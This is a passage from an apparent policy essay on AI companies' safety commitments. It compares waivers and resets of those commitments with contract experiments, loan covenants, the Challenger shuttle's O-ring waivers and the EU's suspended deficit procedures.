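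When costs were low, sellers delivered normal quality in 94% of fixed-price contracts but only 75% of flexible ones. Yet buyers paid more under flexible contracts, about 51 points on average compared with 41. Sellers accepted a poor deal if they had agreed to the exact price, but when the contract allowed a higher price, some felt cheated if they did not get it. Of the 68 sellers in the main sessions, 41 delivered low quality at least once, and 24 of those did so only under flexible contracts.

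A vague safety commitment may cause the same trouble as a flexible contract. If a company promises to "consider delaying" a release, some employees will take this as a promise to delay. They may feel misled when the company goes ahead, even though it has not broken or changed any rule.

Sellers were also less tolerant when competition had not set the terms. In sessions where a random draw replaced the auction but produced the same range of prices, normal quality under fixed-price contracts fell from 94% to 84%. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, so they cannot count on the acceptance that contracts seem to gain from an open auction.

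Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's 2015 follow-up, *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, tested what happens if the buyer can revise the contract. Its 692 students included participants from the main sessions of the earlier study. In one version, the buyer could replace either type of contract with a new price after learning the seller's costs, and the seller could not object.

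Among these students, an agreement still shaped what people regarded as fair even when it could be rewritten. When costs were low, sellers with fixed-price contracts delivered low quality in 6% of cases, the same rate as in sessions where nobody could rewrite the contract. They did not hold it against buyers who could have raised the price and chose not to. This is some evidence against the view that a promise is worthless if the party who made it can change it.

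Sellers' reactions to an actual change in the contract depended on who gained from it. When costs were high, a buyer could raise the fixed price to let the trade go ahead. Buyers did this in 80% of such cases, and sellers then delivered low quality 15% of the time, about as often as under flexible contracts. When buyers rewrote the contract only to pay less, sellers delivered low quality in 52% of fixed-price contracts and 55% of flexible ones.

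Those figures give a rough estimate of the override cost, the unknown *k* in the theory. After allowing for price, a self-serving change raised the chance of low quality by about 48 percentage points. Low quality cost the buyer 40 points, so the average penalty was about 19 points. The auction had pushed most fixed prices to within a few points of the minimum of 35, so a buyer who rewrote a typical contract could save only 3 or 4 points. Most buyers could therefore expect to lose more than they saved by making a self-serving change.

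The employees and partners who relied on an AI company's original promise are the people most like these sellers. They can work less carefully, refuse extra tasks or leave, and no contract can prevent all of this. A reset that lets the company sell a dangerous model sooner might therefore provoke them more than one that corrects a faulty test. Members of the public may face more of the danger, but they have no comparable way to respond.

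The high rates of retaliation in this experiment come from well under a hundred contract changes, because buyers rewrote contracts for their own benefit in only 4% to 6% of low-cost cases. Buyers also chose whether to make these changes, so those who did may have set prices differently from other buyers. Because partners changed every round, the study could not show whether sellers would trust a buyer less after that buyer broke an agreement. It also measured how people respond after a change, while deterrence concerns what people do before one.

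### Announced plans and room to manoeuvre

AI frameworks contain many statements of intent that do not bind the company. Fehr and colleagues tested similar statements by letting buyers with flexible contracts announce what they planned to pay if costs turned out low or high, though the buyers were free to ignore their announcements.

The option to make an announcement reduced low quality under flexible contracts from 23% to 12% when costs were low. Buyers who stayed silent did about as well as those who announced low prices, perhaps because sellers took silence as a sign that the price would be low. Buyers who announced a high price and then paid a low one did worse, because sellers delivered low quality much more often. For a company that doubts it will pause, a vague announcement of a future pause could be worse than saying nothing. This risk may make companies more careful about what they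 promise, which is good for honesty but could leave the public with weaker commitments.

The results also bear on whether a company should write exceptions into its commitment or change it when needed. When buyers could rewrite the contract, they earned an average of 85.4 points with fixed-price contracts and 80.8 with flexible ones. With a fixed-price contract, they could keep the fixed price in ordinary cases and raise it when the seller's costs were high. Flexible contracts made sellers expect more in both cases.

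The flexible contract in the experiment gave buyers a much wider choice than most escape clauses allow, so this result may not favour a strict safety rule that leaders amend in unusual circumstances over a rule with a narrow escape clause. Fehr and colleagues had also tested a version in 2011 that capped the price at 95 instead of 140. When costs were high, that left only one possible price, and the rate of normal quality rose from 70% to 95%, although sellers received slightly less. By analogy, an escape clause that applies under one specific, checkable condition should cause less resentment than one that depends on the chief executive's judgement.

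### Backing down in public

Political scientists use the term *audience cost* for the support a leader loses at home by making a threat and then backing down. It is one possible source of the override cost, and it depends on outsiders who may not deal directly with the leader.

In survey experiments reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president's response to one country's invasion of another. In some versions the president stayed out from the start, and in others the president threatened to use force but then did not send troops. Respondents disapproved more of the president who had made an empty threat, and their disapproval increased with how far the president had escalated before backing down.

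If two AI companies released equally dangerous models with the same unfinished safeguards, but only one had promised to wait, Tomz's findings suggest that company would attract more criticism. The extra criticism would give it a reason to finish its safeguards, but would also give other companies a reason never to make the promise.

Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger challenged the usual reading of such results in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016). When a president threatens force and then backs down, some respondents disapprove of the threat itself, not only of the inconsistency. Their experiment separated the two reactions, and they concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. Few members of the public would object to an AI company's promise to be careful, so probably only the inconsistency part of the audience cost carries over to AI,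 and that part may be smaller than the original experiments suggested.

A good explanation can further reduce the penalty for backing down. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), found that presidents lost less support if they justified backing down with new information. Participants reading about an imaginary crisis could not check what the president had learned. A company also knows much more about its models than the public does, and can usually point to something new, such as a better test or a rival's release. In 2026, Anthropic published its reasons when it gave up its commitment to pause. Such explanations may be sincere, but if the public excuses any company that offers one, the expected penalty for a reset will be small.

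### From students to companies

This evidence may not apply to companies, because it all comes from students and survey respondents. They have no board or investors, and they are not competing for a market worth billions. Participants in the 2015 trading experiment earned about 50 Swiss francs for two hours' work.

The objection is strongest against the tax experiments. Muehlbacher and Kirchler (2016), in *Taxperiments*, describe a study that compared people's behaviour in a tax experiment with what they said about their own taxes and how tax officers had classified them. The correlations were extremely low and none was statistically significant. Other comparisons have produced somewhat better results, including one that found a low but positive correlation between hypothetical decisions, people's own reports and government data. An amnesty could still push behaviour in the same direction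 inside and outside the laboratory, even if the experiment cannot identify which people evade tax. But students' compliance rates are not a sound basis for predicting how many safeguards a company will finish.

The contract experiments are better evidence about employees, who, like the participants, decide individually how carefully to work. Fehr and colleagues also cite some support from business, a field experiment in which Rajkamal Iyer and Antoinette Schoar ordered custom-made pens from wholesalers and then tried to force the price down. Many of the wholesalers refused, even though they would lose a valuable sale.

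The rarity of self-serving changes in the laboratory is much less reassuring, because buyers usually had only a few points to gain. Fehr and colleagues note that the temptation was low. In the earlier example, a pause cost the AI company ten times as much as a waiver. Such a company has far more reason to rewrite its promise than the buyers had, and angry employees would need to do much more damage to stop it.

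Survey experiments have a different weakness, because respondents can express disapproval without acting on it. Disapproval may lose a president votes, but it hurts an AI company only if someone acts on it, for example by cancelling a subscription, resigning or passing a law. The company's investors might even welcome a waiver that gets a product to market sooner. Kertzer and Brutger found that audience costs vary considerably with the leader's constituency. If a company answers mainly to investors, public anger may do little to deter it from backing down.

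## Loan covenants: triggers that are often waived and still work

Business loans show how waivers work when far more money is at stake than in laboratory experiments. Most large corporate loan contracts contain financial covenants, in which the borrower promises to keep a figure from its accounts, such as its debt or net worth, above or below a stated limit. Borrowers know that lenders often waive breaches, but covenants still affect their behavior, mainly because the waiver has to come from someone else, who can charge for it.

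### A breach and the price of a waiver

Suppose a restaurant chain owes a bank $200 million. The contract limits its debt to four times its yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, a rough measure of the cash a business generates. The chain earns $60 million, so its debt is 3.3 times its earnings. If earnings fall to $45 million, the ratio rises to 4.4 and the chain has broken the contract, even though it has made every payment on time.

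The chain must tell the bank immediately. The bank can now stop lending, demand full repayment and seize collateral (Griffin, Nini and Smith 2023, *Losing Control?*). Lenders usually look more closely at the borrower's finances instead, then sign a waiver that excuses the borrower from the covenant for a fixed period. In return, they may demand changes to the contract. Suppose this bank charges a fee of 0.25%, raises the interest rate by half a percentage point and asks for monthly accounts instead of quarterly ones. The chain pays $500,000 at once and another $1 million a year, and the bank watches it more closely.

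If the chain could have stayed under the limit by spending $1 million to cut its costs, it would have been better off doing so, even if it had been certain of getting the waiver. In the formula for preparing, this is the case where the loss from a waiver exceeds the cost of preparation.

A breach can also keep much of its effect after lenders waive it. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, quote a 2003 filing by Chart House Enterprises, a restaurant company. Its lenders had waived its failure to meet two covenants, but the company postponed any significant spending on remodelling its restaurants while talks with the lenders continued. Commercial lenders told Chava and Roberts that after a breach they might also shorten the loan, ask for more collateral or advise managers to invest less.

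### How often lenders waive and rewrite

Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, studied covenants in a large sample of corporate loans from the Dealscan database. They found that lenders set covenant thresholds tightly and that borrowers violate them fairly often, in many cases without being in financial distress.

Chava and Roberts built their data in the same way, from loans made between 1994 and 2005. Some of these loans set a minimum for the borrower's net worth, and others for its current ratio, which is its short-term assets divided by its short-term debts. At some point, 31% of the firms with a net worth covenant breached it, and 37% of those with a current ratio covenant breached theirs. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012) examined the regulatory filings of all US nonfinancial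 firms from 1996 to 2008 and found that 10% to 20% reported a breach in any given year.

Griffin and colleagues read the loan amendments that followed these breaches and found that more than half of the breaches did not lead to a major change, such as a higher interest rate, a smaller loan or a forced sale of assets, though some of the borrowers may still have paid a fee. A borrower close to a breach therefore has good reason to expect a waiver and some reason to expect that it will cost little.

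Lenders and borrowers also rewrite the contracts themselves. *Renegotiation of financial contracts* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) followed 1,000 loan agreements between US public companies and their lenders. The two sides changed the amount, interest rate or length of 75% of the loans before they were due to end, and of more than 90% of the loans meant to last over a year. Fewer than 18% of these renegotiations had any link to a breach or a missed payment. Since the study counted only the first change to each loan, it understates how often contracts change. A later study by Roberts, *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, found that a typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, about once every nine months.

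Changes to a covenant can also favour the lender. Luneva (2025), in *Explaining Debt Covenant Amendments*, separated short waivers from lasting changes. In her sample of 1,068 loans to 110 companies, about 29% had a lasting change to a financial covenant. In 43% of those cases the borrower had neither breached a covenant nor expected to, and the new terms were stricter more often than looser. Because a lender has to agree to any change, it can use one to tighten the contract. If an AI company can rewrite its safety commitment alone, nobody involved in the decision has a lender's interest in making it stricter.

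### What happens just past the line

Dichev and Skinner took the tight covenant limits and frequent breaches as a sign that lenders do not impose serious consequences. Chava and Roberts tested this by looking at how much firms invest after a breach.

Chava and Roberts used a regression discontinuity design, which here compares firms just above and just below a covenant's threshold. Comparing all firms that breach with all those that don't would mislead, because a firm with falling sales may both breach a covenant and have fewer projects worth funding. Suppose a covenant requires a net worth of at least $1 billion. Firms with $1.05 billion and $0.95 billion are probably much alike, but only the second has given its lender the right to demand repayment. If investment falls suddenly at the threshold, instead of gradually as net worth declines, the breach is the likely cause.

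In simplified form, their equation is

investment = α + β*B* + γ*X* + firm effect + quarter effect + error

Investment is a firm's capital spending in a quarter, divided by its existing stock of capital. *B* is 1 if the firm was in breach in the previous quarter and 0 otherwise. *X* stands for other influences, such as cash flow and investment opportunities. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect all firms at once. β then measures the effect of the breach on investment.

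The estimated β was about −0.01, meaning that a breach cut investment by about 1% of the firm's capital per quarter, or 13% of what it would normally have invested. Among firms within 20% of the covenant threshold, the estimates ranged from 0.7% to 1%. The raw figures show a much larger drop for firms with a current ratio covenant, from 8.6% of capital per quarter before the breach to 5.1% after it, so most of that drop probably came from the firms' other troubles.

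Lenders rarely demand repayment after a breach, so an average effect this large must come largely from cases that ended in a waiver or a new agreement. Chava and Roberts warn against assuming that the cuts helped the firms, because a lender may block sound projects as well as reckless ones.

The effect depended on the lender. Investment fell by 2.3% of capital at firms with a single lender, but by 0.3% at firms that had borrowed from a large group. It fell by 1.7% at firms with a new lender and by 0.2% at firms with a long-standing one. Chava and Roberts think that large groups of lenders discourage bad conduct before a breach, which leaves less to correct afterward. This would fit Dewatripont and Maskin's argument that rescues are harder to arrange with several lenders. However, firms that borrow from large groups are likely to differ in other ways too.

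Nini, Smith and Sufi found that, besides changing their investment, firms made fewer acquisitions, reduced their debt, paid less to shareholders and were more likely to replace their chief executive after a breach. Their amended loan agreements contained stronger restrictions. Operating results and share prices then improved, and the researchers concluded that the lenders' actions had raised the value of the average firm in breach.

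### What borrowers do before a breach

These studies mostly measure what happens after a borrower breaches a covenant, but deterrence has to appear before a breach. One sign of it is how hard borrowers try to avoid breaching.

Under the debt covenant hypothesis, managers choose accounting methods that keep their firms from breaching loan covenants. Researchers test this by sorting loans by slack, the distance between the borrower's reported figure and the limit. If managers don't try to influence the figure, about as many firms should narrowly breach the limit as narrowly meet it. If many more narrowly meet it, that suggests some managers have adjusted their figures to comply. Dichev and Skinner found clear support for the hypothesis.

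Bordeman and Demerjian (2022) repeated the test in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?* They got similar results for the original period, although these were sensitive to how finely they grouped the data, and the hypothesis also held up for 2000 to 2019. But they found no support for it in the most common financial covenants. Poor measurement is one possible reason. Chava and Roberts avoided covenants based on debt and earnings because "debt" can mean total debt in one contract and only long-term or secured debt in another, so an outsider may misjudge how close a firm is to its limit.

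If a breach had no consequences, managers would have no reason to avoid one, so the jump is evidence that covenants influence borrowers even when waivers are common. It is weaker evidence that covenants make loans safer. A restaurant chain that records a sale a month early to meet its earnings target is no better able to repay its debt. Similarly, an AI developer that chose an easier test to stay below a capability threshold would not have made its model any safer.

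In *Tough Love*, Spyridopoulos found more substantial changes. To test whether strict covenants improve performance or lenders just impose them on certain kinds of firm, he used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how strict a loan is but should not otherwise affect the firm's performance. Stricter covenants raised profits and lowered operating costs, but only in firms with weak governance, such as those with no large shareholder or with boards dominated by insiders. Strict covenants are also breached more often, so some of the improvement may have come after lenders stepped in.

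### Why lenders draw lines they expect to waive

Lenders may set a covenant so tight that they often have to excuse borrowers for breaching it. In *Design and Renegotiation of Debt Covenants*, Gârleanu and Zwiebel (2003) attribute this tightness to the borrower knowing its own business better than the lender does.

In an example with made-up numbers, two business owners, one careful and one reckless, each want a loan and may later want to expand. Expanding would be worthwhile but would make the loan riskier, costing the lender $1 million if the owner is careful and $9 million if the owner is reckless. The lender cannot tell the two apart, so without a covenant it charges each an extra $5 million to cover the average loss.

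With a covenant, the owner needs the lender's permission to expand. The lender investigates, learns the true cost and asks for that amount. The investigation and legal work add $2 million, which the owner also pays. The careful owner pays $3 million instead of $5 million, so she offers to accept the covenant. The reckless owner would pay $11 million with a covenant, so he refuses it. His refusal shows the lender that he is reckless, and the lender charges him $9 million.

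If the lender had known from the start which owners were careful, it could have charged the careful owner $1 million and left out the covenant. The covenant's tight limit makes up for what the lender does not know. It also saves effort, because the lender only has to investigate when the owner wants to expand. Both sides expect the waiver from the beginning, so it does not show that the lender was weak or that the covenant failed.

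Gârleanu and Zwiebel tried to explain why lenders nearly always give up rights in a renegotiation. In Luneva's data, however, lasting changes tightened covenants more often than they loosened them. The theory therefore fits short waivers better than lasting amendments.

Luneva also used a model of lending to estimate that a lasting amendment costs an average firm about $4 million, or 0.22% of its market value, and a waiver $273 million, or nearly 15%. The waiver estimate is hard to believe because it is twice the average loss from leaving the wrong party in control. At that cost, borrowers and lenders in her model would hardly ever agree to a waiver, but real ones often do. She suggests that the estimate may combine the costs of several waivers, damage to the borrower's reputation, and the value of projects it gives up to avoid a breach. Her finding that waivers cost more than amendments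 is more plausible than the amounts, because the two sides can negotiate an amendment calmly in advance but have to arrange a waiver in a hurry.

### Looser covenants and fewer breaches

Griffin and colleagues collected reports from 9,618 US firms and found that the share reporting a covenant breach fell by about 70% between 1997 and 2019. The share peaked at 18% in the 2001 recession and settled at around 5% from 2012. Over the same period, the number of financial covenants in an average loan fell by almost half, and lenders set the remaining ones at looser levels.

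A fall like this could mean that borrowers were healthier, or that lenders had stopped noticing trouble. To find out, Griffin and colleagues treated a covenant like a medical test. Let *d* be the share of firms in distress, *T* the share of distressed firms that breach a covenant and *F* the share of healthy firms that do. The breach rate is then

*dT* + (1 − *d*)*F*

Suppose 5% of firms are in distress, and 70% of distressed firms and 5% of healthy firms breach a covenant. Distressed firms in breach then make up 3.5% of all firms, and healthy firms in breach make up 4.75%. The total breach rate is about 8%, and more than half of the breaches are false alarms.

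A breach counted as a false alarm if the lender waived it without a major change to the loan. The false alarm rate fell from over 5% in the late 1990s to under 0.5% in 2019, which accounted for 61% of the decline in breaches. A fall in the number of distressed firms explained another 25%. The other 14% came from covenants catching a smaller share of distressed firms, which fell from more than 70% to closer to 50% after the 2008 financial crisis. When a firm went bankrupt without an earlier breach, its lenders recovered 7 to 11 percentage points less of their money.

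Much of the change came from a shift in the type of borrower, because public companies had grown and larger firms get looser covenants. Griffin and colleagues also think lenders became more willing to miss some distressed firms during the 2010s, when interest rates were low and credit was plentiful. They found no evidence that firms had become better at manipulating their accounts.

Some loans drop these regular checks. Tung (2022), in *Do Lenders Still Monitor*, describes "cov-lite" loans, which do not require the borrower to keep its finances within set limits. Lenders accept the extra risk in exchange for higher interest and fees, and they may have less power to insist on covenants when many other lenders are offering money.

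AI companies can also make a threshold harder to reach by raising it. The loan figures suggest that this could remove mostly false alarms and still let more real dangers through. Griffin and colleagues could tell the two apart because they knew which firms later went bankrupt. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models, and disasters would have to happen before anyone could compile one.

### What AI commitments lack

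The most important difference between loan covenants and AI safety commitments is who grants the waiver. A borrower has to persuade a lender that may lose money by agreeing. According to Roberts and Sufi, a group of lenders usually needs a simple majority to waive a breach, and often a unanimous vote to change the interest rate or collateral. OpenAI can waive its commitments without consent from anyone outside the company.

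Lenders also charge for waivers, for example by adding half a percentage point to the interest rate, which compensates them for the extra risk. A developer that waives its own commitment may lose trust or staff, but it pays nothing to the people it has put at greater risk, and no fee could make up for a biological attack. It would be better to tie an AI waiver to something that reduces the danger, such as limiting the release to a small group of customers or letting outside testers monitor how people use the model.

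Penalties like these would also provide an option between a full pause and no consequence. A bank that could only demand immediate repayment or do nothing would often do nothing, just as the bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model keeps funding a poor project to limit its loss. Lenders stay credible partly because they have many smaller measures they are willing to use. If the only consequence in an AI commitment is a long halt to training, the developer's leaders have a similar reason to waive it.

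After a breach, the lender also gains influence over the borrower's later decisions. Chart House put off remodelling its restaurants, and Nini and colleagues found that firms in breach were more likely to change their chief executive. When an AI company grants itself a waiver, its leaders keep their positions and powers. A safety framework could copy the loan contract, for example by giving an outside body a say over the company's next release after any waiver.

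Loan covenants are part of a contract that a court can enforce. The bank seldom has to sue, but its ability to do so gives the borrower a reason to negotiate. An AI developer, subject to any legal duties, can change a voluntary framework without asking anyone who relied on it.

Covenant breaches are also easier to see than breaches of AI safety commitments. US securities rules require a company to report a breach that its lenders have waived, including the amount owed and how long the waiver lasts. These rules let Griffin and colleagues count breaches over more than twenty years. A covenant's limit is usually a number from the company's accounts, yet managers seem to adjust their figures to stay within it. They would have far more room to do this if the limit depended on a company's overall judgement of its AI model.

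The public is also missing from the negotiation. Gârleanu and Zwiebel argue that the party with less information tends to get strong rights at the start and give them up as it learns more. The public knows much less than a developer about what a model can do, so by this reasoning it should start with a strict veto and relax it when the developer shows that the model is safe. The public has no such veto because, unlike a lender with money to offer, it supplies nothing that a developer must bargain for.

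To solve this, the veto would need to go to a body whose job is to protect the public, rather than to a business partner. Lenders protect their own money, and other people can suffer for it. Griffin and colleagues cite studies in which firms cut jobs and research after a breach. An investor or cloud provider with the power to block an AI release could likewise waive the commitment in return for a larger share of the profits.

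Competition could make even that body more lenient. Roberts and Sufi note that borrowers get better terms when they can credibly threaten to go to another lender. If developers could choose their own outside reviewer, they would have an incentive to pick a lenient one, which would give reviewers an incentive to be lenient.

### Triggers that need no decision

Some loan terms take effect automatically. Roberts and Sufi found that 73% of the agreements in their sample contained a pricing grid, a schedule that raises or lowers the interest rate as the borrower's finances change. A typical grid adds a quarter of a percentage point when debt rises by half a year's earnings. The imaginary restaurant chain's ratio of debt to annual earnings rose from 3.3 to 4.4, so with a typical grid it would already have been paying about half a point more before it asked for a waiver.

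Roberts and Sufi found that loans with these grids were about as likely to be renegotiated as loans without them. But the grids changed which side had a reason to ask for new terms. A borrower in decline is happy to keep its old interest rate, so without a grid the lender has to ask for a change. A grid raises the rate automatically, in some cases to double the original margin over the market rate, which gives the borrower a reason to go to the lender.

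An AI commitment could work the same way. If a model scored above a set level, access to it could narrow automatically, and the developer would have to convince an outside body to lift the limit. Delay would then hurt the developer, which would benefit from delay if a pause began only after someone decided to start one.

Contingent convertible bonds, which banks sell to investors, are more automatic than loan covenants. They turn into shares or lose value when the bank's capital falls below a stated level, without investors having to declare a default or vote on a waiver. The bank therefore owes less just when it is in trouble. But its capital depends on how it values its loans and other assets, so the bank has some room to avoid the trigger through its accounts. An automatic AI trigger would have the same weakness if the developer ran the test.

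## Public rules that were repeatedly waived: three histories

A lender can charge a borrower for waiving a covenant. Public officials also waive rules, but they may have more to lose by enforcing them. NASA kept flying the Space Shuttle with damaged seals until one failed and killed all seven people on board. European finance ministers suspended proceedings against France and Germany over their budget deficits, and governments later rewrote the rules. American carmakers got extra years to meet emission limits, yet they introduced catalytic converters in 1975, the year set by the original law.

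These three cases show how one waiver can lead to another, and what may keep people working on a problem after a deadline has slipped. They cannot show how often waivers do harm, because they were picked for their different endings. Budgets, technology and politics also affected what people did in each case.

### Flying with damaged seals

The contractor Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. Each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping, the second as a backup. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

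A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, which could keep the backup ring from sealing. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reclassified the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and whose failure could kill the crew. The reclassified joint did not meet a NASA requirement that most systems be able to survive a failure. NASA headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers later told investigators that the purpose of the waiver was to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

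The rings suffered more damage as flights continued. After a flight in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring that had sealed. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA accepted erosion within that limit, which left a margin of about 5%.

Then, in June 1985, inspectors took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The main ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed, and the gas had started to erode the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, responded in July by imposing a launch constraint on all later flights. He could also lift the constraint himself, and he waived it for each of the next six launches. The Commission's records show the damage that inspectors found after those flights:

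| Flight | Launch date | Damage to the O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Signs of heat on a nozzle ring |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | Erosion of a nozzle ring in two places |
| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | None |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | Erosion of a nozzle ring; gas past the main ring in two joints between segments |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Erosion in both nozzle joints; gas past the main ring in one |
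| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | Erosion in a nozzle joint and a joint between segments; gas past the main ring in the other nozzle joint |

Challenger launched on 28 January 1986 and broke apart 73 seconds later, after gas escaped through a joint between two segments. Mulloy had placed his constraint only on the nozzle joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him why the nozzle failure had not made him doubt the same kind of analysis for the other joints. He answered that the nozzle's leak check used too little pressure, so the putty in the joint could hide a ring that was not sealing. The joints between segments already had a stronger check.

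But the stronger check also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings in flight. When NASA doubled the pressure in the nozzle checks from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage to a nozzle ring rose from 12% to 56%, and after another doubling it reached 88%. Mulloy agreed that the check could cause the holes, but NASA kept it because it showed that the rings could seal, and used the results to justify further flights.

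### Who paid for the waivers

Mulloy faced almost no consequences for granting a waiver. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but the senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to propose closing old problems. Thiokol's Brian Russell recommended closing this one while his team was still trying to fix it, and later explained that he did so "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed in the tracking system.

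Parachute problems received more attention than the O-ring joints because they cost NASA money. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying NASA records and interviewing the people involved, recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that the booster project's manager said he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster it had planned to reuse. A damaged O-ring had no serious economic consequences as long as the shuttle came back.

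Thiokol kept working on the joints. It set up a task force in August 1985 and sent NASA 43 design ideas for the joints between segments and 20 for the nozzle joints. But in October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!" He wrote that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the work and that other departments were holding it up. The waivers cannot explain all of this delay. NASA headquarters had asked for a review of the joints in April 1984, more than a year before Mulloy imposed the constraint, and did not get a full answer until August 1985. But by waiving the constraint, Mulloy gave up a chance to make the next flight depend on a solution.

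### How damage became normal

The Commission concluded that NASA had waived launch constraints at the expense of safety. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe return made managers more willing to take the same risk again.

Vaughan had also expected to find misconduct, but she changed her mind after reading the records and argues that the waivers followed NASA's rules. A launch constraint required an extra review before a flight but did not ground the shuttle, and a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place and allowed an exception. The phrase "acceptable risk" also appeared in the paperwork for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA assumed that an experimental vehicle could never be completely safe. Some of the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the analyses that justified earlier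 flights.

Vaughan calls what happened the *normalization of deviance*. When engineers first found damage, they treated it as a warning. They studied it, estimated how much a ring could withstand and agreed with managers that the risk was acceptable. The next flight's safe return became a precedent for accepting similar damage. Over time people accepted more damage, without anyone having to make a single decision to take a large risk.

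Her account of the rules is partly convincing. Under a 1980 letter from Marshall, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy told the Commission that his reviews checked whether new damage was within "our experience base". That test is easier to pass, and it gets easier each time a shuttle returns damaged, because the damage becomes part of the experience base.

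It can also miss a pattern. The Commission found heat damage to the O-rings on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but only three cases on the twenty flights at 66°F or warmer. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made that comparison before Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints reached 53°F, but its managers overruled them after pressure from Marshall.

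Vaughan probably plays down the earlier warnings too much. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote that a failed joint could cause a catastrophe. Vaughan points out that "catastrophe" was a routine category in NASA's paperwork, so managers did not read his memo as a strong warning. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is not routine language. When he read a draft of Vaughan's book, he complained, "You make us sound like puppets."

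Normalization adds a change in perceived danger to the theory of expected waivers. In the earlier example, staff who saw a waiver learned that their leaders were lax. At NASA, people also came to believe that the danger was smaller than they had thought. But a few safe flights are weak evidence of that, because even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, six in a row would return safely 78% of the time. An AI company that released a dangerous model without the promised safeguards and saw no attack for six months could make the same mistake.

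### The same problem after a disaster

In 2003, foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, and struck its wing during launch. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its return and killed its crew of seven. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* describes how engineers asked for detailed images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but NASA managers turned them down.

NASA had also continued to grant waivers. *Florida Today* counted 1,672 for flaws in critical systems, twice as many as when Challenger launched, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*. Some of the paperwork was out of date and NASA later removed it, so the total alone does not show that the shuttle had become more dangerous. Stronger evidence comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which found that shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis.

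The board recommended that an independent engineering authority control technical requirements and waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to the journalist Graham Warwick. The loss of Challenger had harmed NASA far more than any lender's fee would have, but 17 years later the shuttle programme was still granting its own exceptions. OpenAI's chief executive has similar power over the company's safety commitments.

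### Europe's deficit limit

A group of governments will not necessarily enforce a rule more strictly than the manager inside NASA's programme who granted its waivers. Under the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, member states agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of gross domestic product. If a country exceeded the limit, the European Commission could recommend action, and the Council of national finance ministers would decide whether to take it. The procedure could end in fines.

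In November 2003, the European Commission proposed that the Council give France and Germany formal notice to reduce their deficits, but the proposal did not win enough votes. Instead, the ministers put both procedures on hold and welcomed the two countries' public commitment to bring their deficits below 3% in 2005, according to Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France* (2004). They also made specific suggestions to each country. This gave both countries a target but put less pressure on them than formal notice would have.

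The ministers had a reason to be lenient, since any of them might need the same favour later. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, note that the Council soon declined to start an early warning procedure against Italy as well. Rescues in Dewatripont and Maskin's lending model need everyone's consent, but the Council could be lenient without it. Enforcement needed a majority, so adding reluctant voters made leniency easier.

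The European Commission challenged the suspension in the European Court of Justice. The *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the suspension but rejected the complaint that the Council had failed to give notice. The Council could not invent its own way of suspending the procedure, but it could still fail to agree on the next step. King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, reported that the ruling therefore appeared to leave ministers free to ignore later recommendations. The economist Daniel Gros told VOA that the judgment restricted the Council's freedom a little but that the Council still had the last word on fines.

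An AI company could use the same loophole if a pause began only after a committee confirmed that a model had crossed a threshold. The company could keep using the model without a waiver for as long as the committee put off its decision. An automatic trigger, like those in some loans, would close the loophole.

The European Commission reopened the debate on reforming the pact in September 2004. In 2005, governments changed the rules to give countries more time to correct their deficits and to let the Council consider more mitigating circumstances. The change could have been sensible, because a looser limit that governments take seriously restrains borrowing more than a strict one that nobody will enforce during a slump. But it also benefited the governments that the pact was supposed to restrain, and it came soon after they had refused to enforce the original rules against two of the largest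 members.

Deficits before and after 2003 are a poor measure of whether governments made less effort. A country can miss the limit in a slump despite painful cuts, because tax revenue falls and spending on unemployment benefits rises, while in a boom it may meet the limit without trying. A fair test would separate the effects of growth from those of government decisions, then compare countries that expected leniency with those that did not. The episode shows more clearly how a waiver can lead to a reset, because suspending the old procedure left governments with a rule that few expected them to enforce.

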